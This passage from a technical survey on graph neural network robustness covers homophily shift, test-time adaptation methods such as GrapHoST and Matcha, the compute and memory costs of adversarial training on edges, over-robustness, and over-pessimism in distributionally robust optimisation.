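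They then trained GPRGNN on a synthetic two-class graph with strong homophily. GPRGNN's accuracy was 95.9% on a similar test graph but 53.5% on a graph with equally strong heterophily, below the 57.2% of a network that ignores the edges. EvenNet scored 95.3% and 94.6% on the same two graphs.

EvenNet is a version of GPRGNN that uses only even numbers of steps. In a two-class graph, the chance that a two-step walk ends at a node with the starting node's label is

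$$h^2+(1-h)^2,$$

because the label must either stay the same twice or change twice. This is 0.68 for both $h=0.8$ and $h=0.2$, so two-step neighbours are equally informative before and after the reversal. The symmetry depends on having two classes. With seven classes and disagreements spread evenly among them, the chance is 0.65 at $h=0.8$ but only 0.15 at $h=0.2$, close to a random guess.

The attack results may overstate both models' robustness, because the attacker used a GCN as a substitute and did not adapt to either one. But the contrast is still informative. GPRGNN can learn any filter, so it fits the homophily of its training graph closely, and unlike the synthetic shift, an attack on 20% of the edges does not reverse that homophily.

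Adversarial training might push GPRGNN towards a filter like EvenNet's, since the even coefficients also dominated when Gosch and colleagues trained it without local budgets. Such a filter might let the model withstand a reversal of homophily between two classes, although it resembles EvenNet's only approximately because their version of GPRGNN includes self-links.

### Correcting the shift at test time

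If the main problem is a mismatch between the model and the new graph, changing either one at test time should help. In *Does Homophily Help in Robust Test-time Node Classification?*, Jiang, Qiu and Huang (2025) changed the graph and kept the trained GNN fixed. Their method, GrapHoST, trains a second network on the training graph to predict whether an edge joins nodes with the same label. On a homophilic test graph, GrapHoST gives more weight to likely same-label edges and deletes the edges most likely to join nodes with different labels. On a heterophilic graph, it does the opposite.

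On later snapshots of a Bitcoin transaction network, GrapHoST raised the test graph's homophily from 69% to 90% and a GCN's F1 score from 52.4% to 64.3%. Training with EERM gave an F1 score of 50.9%, and training with random edge deletion gave 56.0%. On arXiv papers from later years, GrapHoST raised accuracy from 50.1% to 54.8%. On the Facebook networks, it gained only half a point.

The result depended on which edges were deleted. When Jiang and colleagues deleted the same number of test edges at random, the score fell to 50.4% on the Bitcoin network and 46.5% on arXiv. The two-class formula predicts the same pattern. For a node with ten neighbours, five of which share its label, a weight of 6 gives 68% accuracy. Deleting three neighbours with the other label raises this to 93%, but deleting three at random lowers it to about 66%.

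These gains don't prove that a fall in homophily caused the original errors. GrapHoST also helped when only the node features had shifted. On Chameleon, for example, accuracy rose from 72.3% to 81.2% after the method lowered homophily. Strengthening the majority pattern can also compensate for other problems. The method needs the edge predictor to still work on the new graph, and the supporting theorems don't cover a complete reversal of homophily.

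Bao and colleagues instead adapted the model. They proved that in the two-class setting, if homophily and degree fall but most neighbours still agree, the entire loss of accuracy comes from the representations. Refitting the classifier on top of them would recover nothing. Their method, Matcha, therefore adjusts only the weights that GPRGNN gives to each distance. Without labels, it minimises

$$\frac{\text{spread of representations within predicted classes}}{\text{total spread of representations}},$$

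which is low when the predicted classes form separate clusters. On a version of Cora where homophily fell from 0.8 to 0.2, accuracy rose from 65.7% to 79.0%. On a product graph with the same shift, it rose from 37.8% to 69.8%. The gains were below one point on a Twitch network and on arXiv, where Bao and colleagues had deleted some same-label edges from the test graphs.

Adaptation also reduced the loss under the PR-BCD attack from 20.2 points to 2.3, although an attacker who anticipated the adaptation might do more damage. Unlike adversarial training, Matcha can use the unlabelled test graph to choose new weights, so it doesn't have to settle in advance on one compromise set of weights for every possible graph.

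### The closest experiments to a direct test

EERM and AIA both train against adversarial changes to edges and have been tested on natural structural shifts. Both methods also include other components, so their results do not isolate the effect of training against an edge attack with a fixed budget.

The closest direct evidence comes from logic problems. In *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021) attacked NeuroSAT, a GNN that predicts whether a logical formula can be true. A formula consists of clauses such as "$v_1$ or $v_2$ or not $v_3$", all of which must hold. The graph has a node for each clause, variable and negated variable, and edges connect each clause to the variables and negated variables it contains. The attack uses a version of PGD to choose which edges to add or delete.

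The attacker can make large changes without making the label wrong. For example, if $v_1$ is true in a known solution, the attacker can remove the other two terms from the clause above and the solution still works. The attacker can add or remove any terms as long as each clause keeps at least one that is true in that solution. Geisler and colleagues therefore treat the budget as the severity of a possible distribution shift. They report that adversarial training can improve both robustness and generalisation, although this was not their main focus.

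This guarantee is rare in node classification, because the edges alone don't show whether a node's true class has changed. The logic result suggests that training against large edge changes can help when the labels stay correct, but it doesn't show how a citation or social-network model would perform under a natural shift. A direct test would compare the same GNN with and without adversarial training on splits by degree, locality and homophily. Both versions would need the same self-training, which accounted for much of the apparent gain against attacks.

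## The costs: computation, accuracy and lost use of the graph

Worst-case training can multiply the computation per update by ten or more, though several methods avoid most of the extra computation. Clean accuracy usually falls less on graphs than on images, and sometimes rises. A more serious problem on graphs is that, if the uncertainty set is too large, the model may keep its old prediction after a node's correct label has changed, or stop using the edges altogether.

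### Passes through the network

Most training time goes into forward passes, which compute the loss, and backward passes, which compute its gradients. ERM needs one of each per weight update. Adversarial training with $k$ attack steps needs $k$ more of each to build the perturbation. The table gives the counts for $k=10$.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1 | 1 |
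| Group DRO | 1 | 1 |
| SepAT (closed-form perturbation) | 3 | 3 |
| FLAG with ten steps | 10 | 10 |
| Adversarial training with ten steps | 11 | 11 |

Group DRO takes about as much computation as ERM because a single forward pass gives the loss of every example, and updating the group weights takes only a few multiplications. SepAT needs one pass on the clean features and one for each sign of the perturbation, however strong the attack. It must also update the direction $w_1$, but Mafi and colleagues do this with a single step on a matrix that has about 10,000 entries for Cora.

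FLAG needs less computation mainly because it takes only three steps. At an equal number of steps, its reuse of gradients saves just one forward and one backward pass. FLAG builds on "free" adversarial training, which updates the weights after every backward pass and so needs only one forward and one backward pass per update. Free training's drawback is that each perturbation targets the weights from before the latest update. On the products graph, Kong and colleagues found that a graph attention network reached 79.4% accuracy with free training, the same as with ordinary training, and 81.8% with FLAG.

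The table leaves out validation, which can double the computation. Gosch and colleagues attack both the training and validation graphs in every epoch. With ten steps per attack, an epoch takes about 22 forward and 21 backward passes. Adversarial training can also use more updates. Xu and colleagues ran five times the usual number of iterations with 20 attack steps in each, so their training took about 105 times as many passes as ordinary training.

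Measured training times are less daunting. On one consumer graphics card, Kong and colleagues trained the graph attention network for 100 epochs in 88 minutes. When they reduced the number of epochs so that FLAG took 91 minutes, it still reached 80.6% accuracy, keeping about half of its gain. For adversarial training on arXiv with local budgets, Gosch and colleagues report about 10 seconds per epoch, so a run of their maximum 3,000 epochs would take a little over eight hours.

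Mafi and colleagues timed attacks on single nodes of Cora. The closed-form attack took 5 milliseconds, compared with 352 milliseconds for Nettack, an established attack that searches for the perturbation. These times are for attacking a trained model, so they don't measure how much faster SepAT is to train.

### Memory

Attacks on edges need far more memory than attacks on features, because the number of node pairs grows with the square of the number of nodes. PubMed has about 9.9 million feature values but 194 million node pairs.

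A dense attack also must store several values per pair of nodes. At four bytes per number, a full matrix for PubMed takes about 1.6 GB. PGD needs 20 GB there, equal to about 13 such matrices, to hold the perturbation, its gradient and intermediate results. At the same multiple, arXiv would need about 1.5 TB, and Gosch and colleagues put the requirement for dense adversarial training at multiple terabytes. EERM ran out of memory on arXiv for a similar reason.

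Sampling random blocks of pairs reduces memory use to less than 20 GB. The values for a block of 3 million pairs take only 12 MB, so most of the remaining memory presumably goes to the network's computation. Local budgets add little time or memory, since the greedy projection of $b$ pairs takes time proportional to $b\log b$ and memory proportional to $b$.

Methods that perturb features can still run short of memory if they store several passes at once. According to Kong and colleagues, methods such as GraphAT, which combine a clean loss and an adversarial loss, need at least twice the memory of ordinary training. FLAG avoids this by adding up the weight gradients one pass at a time.

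### When clean accuracy falls

On images, adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. Kong and colleagues suspect that graphs differ because their node features are often discrete. They point out that adversarial training can also help on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose pixels are mostly close to black or white.

The distance between examples may explain this. If each feature records whether a paper contains a certain word, two papers with different words differ by a full unit in at least one feature. A small perturbation then can't turn one paper into another, so training on the perturbed paper doesn't conflict with a real example. But with continuous features, examples from different classes can lie very close together. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theoretical proof of their conjecture.

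FLAG's effect also varied with the input features and with how a large graph was split into batches. On the protein graph, FLAG harmed two models, both of which used averages of edge features as inputs. DeeperGCN, which used sums instead, improved slightly, from 85.8% to 86.0%. On the products graph, FLAG improved GraphSAGE with two sampling methods but lowered its accuracy from 79.0% to 78.6% when each batch consisted of whole clusters of nodes.

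For attacks on edges, the effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy depends largely on the budget. The fairest comparison is with self-training alone, since the adversarially trained models also used self-training. The table gives clean accuracy for GPRGNN on unseen nodes.

| Graph | Self-training only | With LR-BCD training | With PR-BCD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 73.7% | 73.7% | 72.6% |
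| Cora | 82.7% | 82.4% | 79.9% |
| Cora-ML | 84.6% | 83.3% | 82.5% |
| Pubmed | 79.1% | 80.5% | 80.4% |

Adversarial training without local budgets lowered clean accuracy by one to three points on three of the four graphs. Local budgets avoided most of that loss on Citeseer and Cora, but only about two-fifths on Cora-ML. This fits the earlier finding that PR-BCD leads the model to ignore neighbouring nodes. Both kinds of training raised clean accuracy on Pubmed. Many of these differences are no larger than the standard errors, but the loss on Squirrel, described earlier, shows that local budgets don't always protect clean accuracy.

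A model that can't adjust the weights it gives to neighbours may lose more clean accuracy from adversarial training. On the arXiv dataset, training with LR-BCD lowered APPNP's clean accuracy from 70.6% to 68.2%, while GPRGNN lost only one point. But the training also protected APPNP more. Under an LR-BCD attack on 10% of the edges, it raised APPNP's accuracy from 48.4% to 54.0% and GPRGNN's from 52.3% to 53.5%. Which model is preferable depends on how likely such an attack is.

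### Over-robustness

Robustness is useful only while the original label remains correct. If enough of a node's edges change, its correct label changes too, and a model that keeps its prediction is then wrong. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) calls this over-robustness.

Their definition compares the model $f$ with a reference classifier $g$ that represents the correct label. Suppose both agree on the clean graph $G$. A perturbed graph $\tilde G$ is an adversarial example if the correct label stays the same but the model's prediction changes:

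$$g(\tilde G)=g(G),\qquad f(\tilde G)\neq g(G)$$

It is an over-robust example if the correct label changes but the prediction stays the same:

$$g(\tilde G)\neq g(G),\qquad f(\tilde G)=g(G)$$

Real graphs rarely come with a suitable reference classifier, so Gosch and colleagues used synthetic graphs with 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes had a 0.63% chance of an edge if they were in the same class and a 0.15% chance if they were not, which matches the average numbers of such edges in Cora. Each node had 21 features drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and the parameter $K$ set the distance between the two class centres in standard deviations. Because the probabilities are known, the best possible classifier can serve as the reference classifier $g$. The researchers added 1,000 new nodes to each training graph, one at a time, and attacked the prediction for each.

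Only a few edges decide the correct label. An edge to a node of one class multiplies the odds in favour of that class by $0.63/0.15=4.2$, so an edge to the other class cancels it. The features typically count for about as much as a third of an edge when $K=1$ and three edges when $K=3$. If a node has three neighbours from its own class and one from the other, two new edges to the other class make the numbers equal. A third puts the other class in the majority, and at $K=1$ the features usually can't make up the difference.

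The table shows the accuracy of the best possible classifier and the share of nodes whose correct label changed when Gosch and colleagues added edges to the other class.

| | $K=1$ | $K=3$ | $K=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy without edges | 68.4% | 92.6% | 99.3% |
| Best accuracy with edges | 91.7% | 97.4% | 99.8% |
| Label changed after 1 added edge | 9.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| Label changed after 3 added edges | 46.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
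| Label changed, additions equal to the node's degree | 55.4% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| Label changed, two more additions than its degree | 99.4% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

The more the graph contributes to accuracy, the sooner edge changes alter the correct label.

Gosch and colleagues measured over-robustness as the share of a model's apparent robustness that lies beyond the point where the correct label changes. If a model withstands four added edges but the third changes the correct label, only two of the four count as useful robustness. With a budget equal to each node's degree, 30.3% of a GCN's robustness at $K=0.5$ was over-robustness. All the GNNs they tested had close to as much over-robustness as a network that ignores edges, which has the maximum possible for this attack.

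This figure comes from a deliberately weak attack, which links the target to nodes of the other class whose features are most similar to its own. These links barely change the GNN's average over the neighbours, but they give strong evidence to the reference classifier, which knows the neighbours' labels. Under Nettack, a stronger attack, over-robustness in the same setting was 11.4%. When the attack was strong enough, the usual and corrected measures gave consistent rankings of the models.

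The GNNs could not use this evidence because they receive features and edges as input, but not the known training labels. Label propagation supplies these labels by repeatedly passing each node's known or predicted label along the edges and mixing the result with the starting labels. Adding it to the GCN lowered over-robustness from 30.3% to 20.9% without reducing clean accuracy. It also often improved robustness to true adversarial examples.

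The evidence from real graphs is indirect. On Cora-ML, most of a GCN's predictions stayed the same even after a node gained more edges than it originally had neighbours. Under a weak attack similar to the one above, the prediction for the median node with a single neighbour withstood more than ten changes. Gosch and colleagues suspect that the most robust quarter of the predictions are over-robust, while the least robust quarter account for the GCN's vulnerability to attack.

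Adversarial training can produce over-robustness because it keeps the original labels for every perturbed graph. Local budgets reduce the problem. With a budget of half its degree, the node with three neighbours from its own class and one from the other can gain only two links to the other class, which leaves it with three neighbours from each. The published robustness scores for adversarial training still don't separate useful robustness from over-robustness.

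*Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) examined models that let each node draw on information from many others at once. It tested attacks that add nodes to news-sharing graphs used to detect fake news, and measured how well the changes preserved the graphs' meaning. Some of the models could fail catastrophically even when the changes were meaningful.

### Why accuracy and robustness need not conflict

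Gosch and colleagues also proved that accuracy and robustness need not conflict when the definition of robustness accounts for changes in the correct label. Their objective adds penalties for adversarial and over-robust examples to the ordinary error rate. The best possible classifier has the lowest ordinary error, and if it is also the reference for the correct labels, both penalties are zero because its predictions are compared with themselves. It therefore minimises the objective, whatever the weight of the penalties.

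The theorem covers a single new node added to a fully labelled graph, and it requires a model that can represent the best classifier. Common GNNs may not be able to represent it. For example, in the two-class formula used throughout, a layer with one fixed weight on a node's neighbours can't suit both high and low homophily, so a trade-off remains.

Both penalties are necessary. A model that always predicts the same class has no adversarial examples, since its prediction never changes, but it has many over-robust examples. Ordinary adversarial training only penalises changes in prediction, so a large budget pushes the model towards constant predictions. The Karate Club model that almost ignored its edges is a milder case of this problem.

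### Excessive pessimism in DRO

DRO has a similar weakness when the ball of distributions is too large, because it then contains unrealistic ones in which inputs and labels no longer have their true relation. These distributions tend to have the highest loss, so they dominate training. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Data Geometry* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) attributes the problem to distance measures that do not account for how the data are arranged.

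A KL ball treats the training samples as unrelated. The worst-case weights, as in DR-GNN, are proportional to $\exp(\ell_i/\alpha)$, where $\ell_i$ is the loss of sample $i$. Suppose 98 samples have a loss of 0.2 and two mislabelled ones have a loss of 4. With $\alpha=1$, the mislabelled samples receive 48% of the weight. In a larger ball, with $\alpha=0.5$, they receive 98%, and the model learns almost nothing from the rest.

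Optimising over a Wasserstein ball can move samples in a straight line to places where no real data occur. Liu and colleagues argue that these samples can be too noisy for the model to learn from with confidence.

Their solution, geometric Wasserstein DRO, restricts how probability can move. It first links each training sample to its nearest neighbours in feature space. Probability can then flow only along these links, according to

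$$\frac{dp_i}{dt}=\sum_j w_{ij}\kappa_{ij}(\ell_i-\ell_j)+\beta\sum_j w_{ij}\kappa_{ij}(\log p_j-\log p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the weight of sample $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the link and $\kappa_{ij}$ is the weight of the sample that the probability leaves. The first term moves probability towards samples with higher losses. The second evens out the weights, and $\beta$ sets its strength. After a fixed number of steps, the model updates its parameters on the reweighted samples. The steps reuse losses that the model has already computed, so they need no further passes through the network.

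In the example above, only 5% of the total weight is initially available to a mislabelled sample with five neighbours. A region of difficult samples can still gain weight together, which is closer to what a real shift might look like.

The number of steps replaces the radius, and the protection depends on stopping early. If the flow ran until it settled on a connected set of samples, the weights would become proportional to $\exp(\ell_i/\beta)$, the same form as for the KL ball, however the samples were linked. The method also can't protect against a group of similar samples that are all mislabelled.

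In Liu and colleagues' method, which was not designed for GNNs, links represent similarity between samples rather than edges in an input graph. The topology-aware reweighting method described earlier applies the idea to graph nodes. Restricting the set in this way excludes unrealistic neighbourhoods, but also real ones that are missing from the training graph.

### Choosing the budget, radius and groups

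Every method requires the developer to describe the possible changes in advance. The table lists what each method needs and the likely signs of a poor choice.

| Method | Required choice | Signs of a poor choice |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on edges | Global and local budgets | Too small: accuracy drops under slightly larger attacks. Too large: removing all the edges barely changes the predictions. |
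| Perturbation of features | Step size and number of steps | Clean accuracy falls below that of ERM. |
| DRO over a ball | Radius, or a parameter that replaces it | Too small: results match ERM. Too large: a few noisy samples carry most of the weight. |
| Group DRO | A group label for every training example | All training losses are near zero and the weights stop moving, or one small group takes nearly all the weight. |

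Researchers have little guidance on how large a perturbation to a graph should be. For images, they often limit the change in each pixel to 8/255, a difference people can hardly see. Kong and colleagues note that node features have no established limit of this kind, so they dropped the explicit limit from FLAG and tuned the step size instead.

A network that ignores the graph is a useful baseline for judging attacks on edges. In Kong and colleagues' experiments, such a network reached 55.5% accuracy on arXiv. An LR-BCD attack on 5% of the edges reduced an ordinary GPRGNN to 54.6%, so a developer who expected attacks of that size might do better without the graph. Gosch and colleagues report that adversarial training with a 10% budget doubled the number of edge changes needed to bring GPRGNN's accuracy below that of a network that ignores the graph.

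### Choosing the validation data

Validation can fail to reveal that the attack budget is too large. Gosch and colleagues choose between versions of a model by testing them under the same attack as in training, so both training and selection would then favour a model that ignores neighbouring nodes. Comparing the model's clean accuracy with that of a network without edges would reveal the problem.

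Ngo and colleagues select all their models on clean validation data. This avoids assuming a budget, but it ignores any robustness a model gains by losing some clean accuracy. A developer who tunes the strength of adversarial training this way may choose the weakest setting.

Natural shift raises the same difficulty. In the GOOD benchmark, the choice between shifted and unshifted validation data sometimes mattered far more than the choice between ERM and group DRO. When labelled data from the new graph are unavailable, as they often are, a developer can hold out one end of the training range for validation, such as the nodes with the lowest degree. This helps only if the real shift goes in the same direction.
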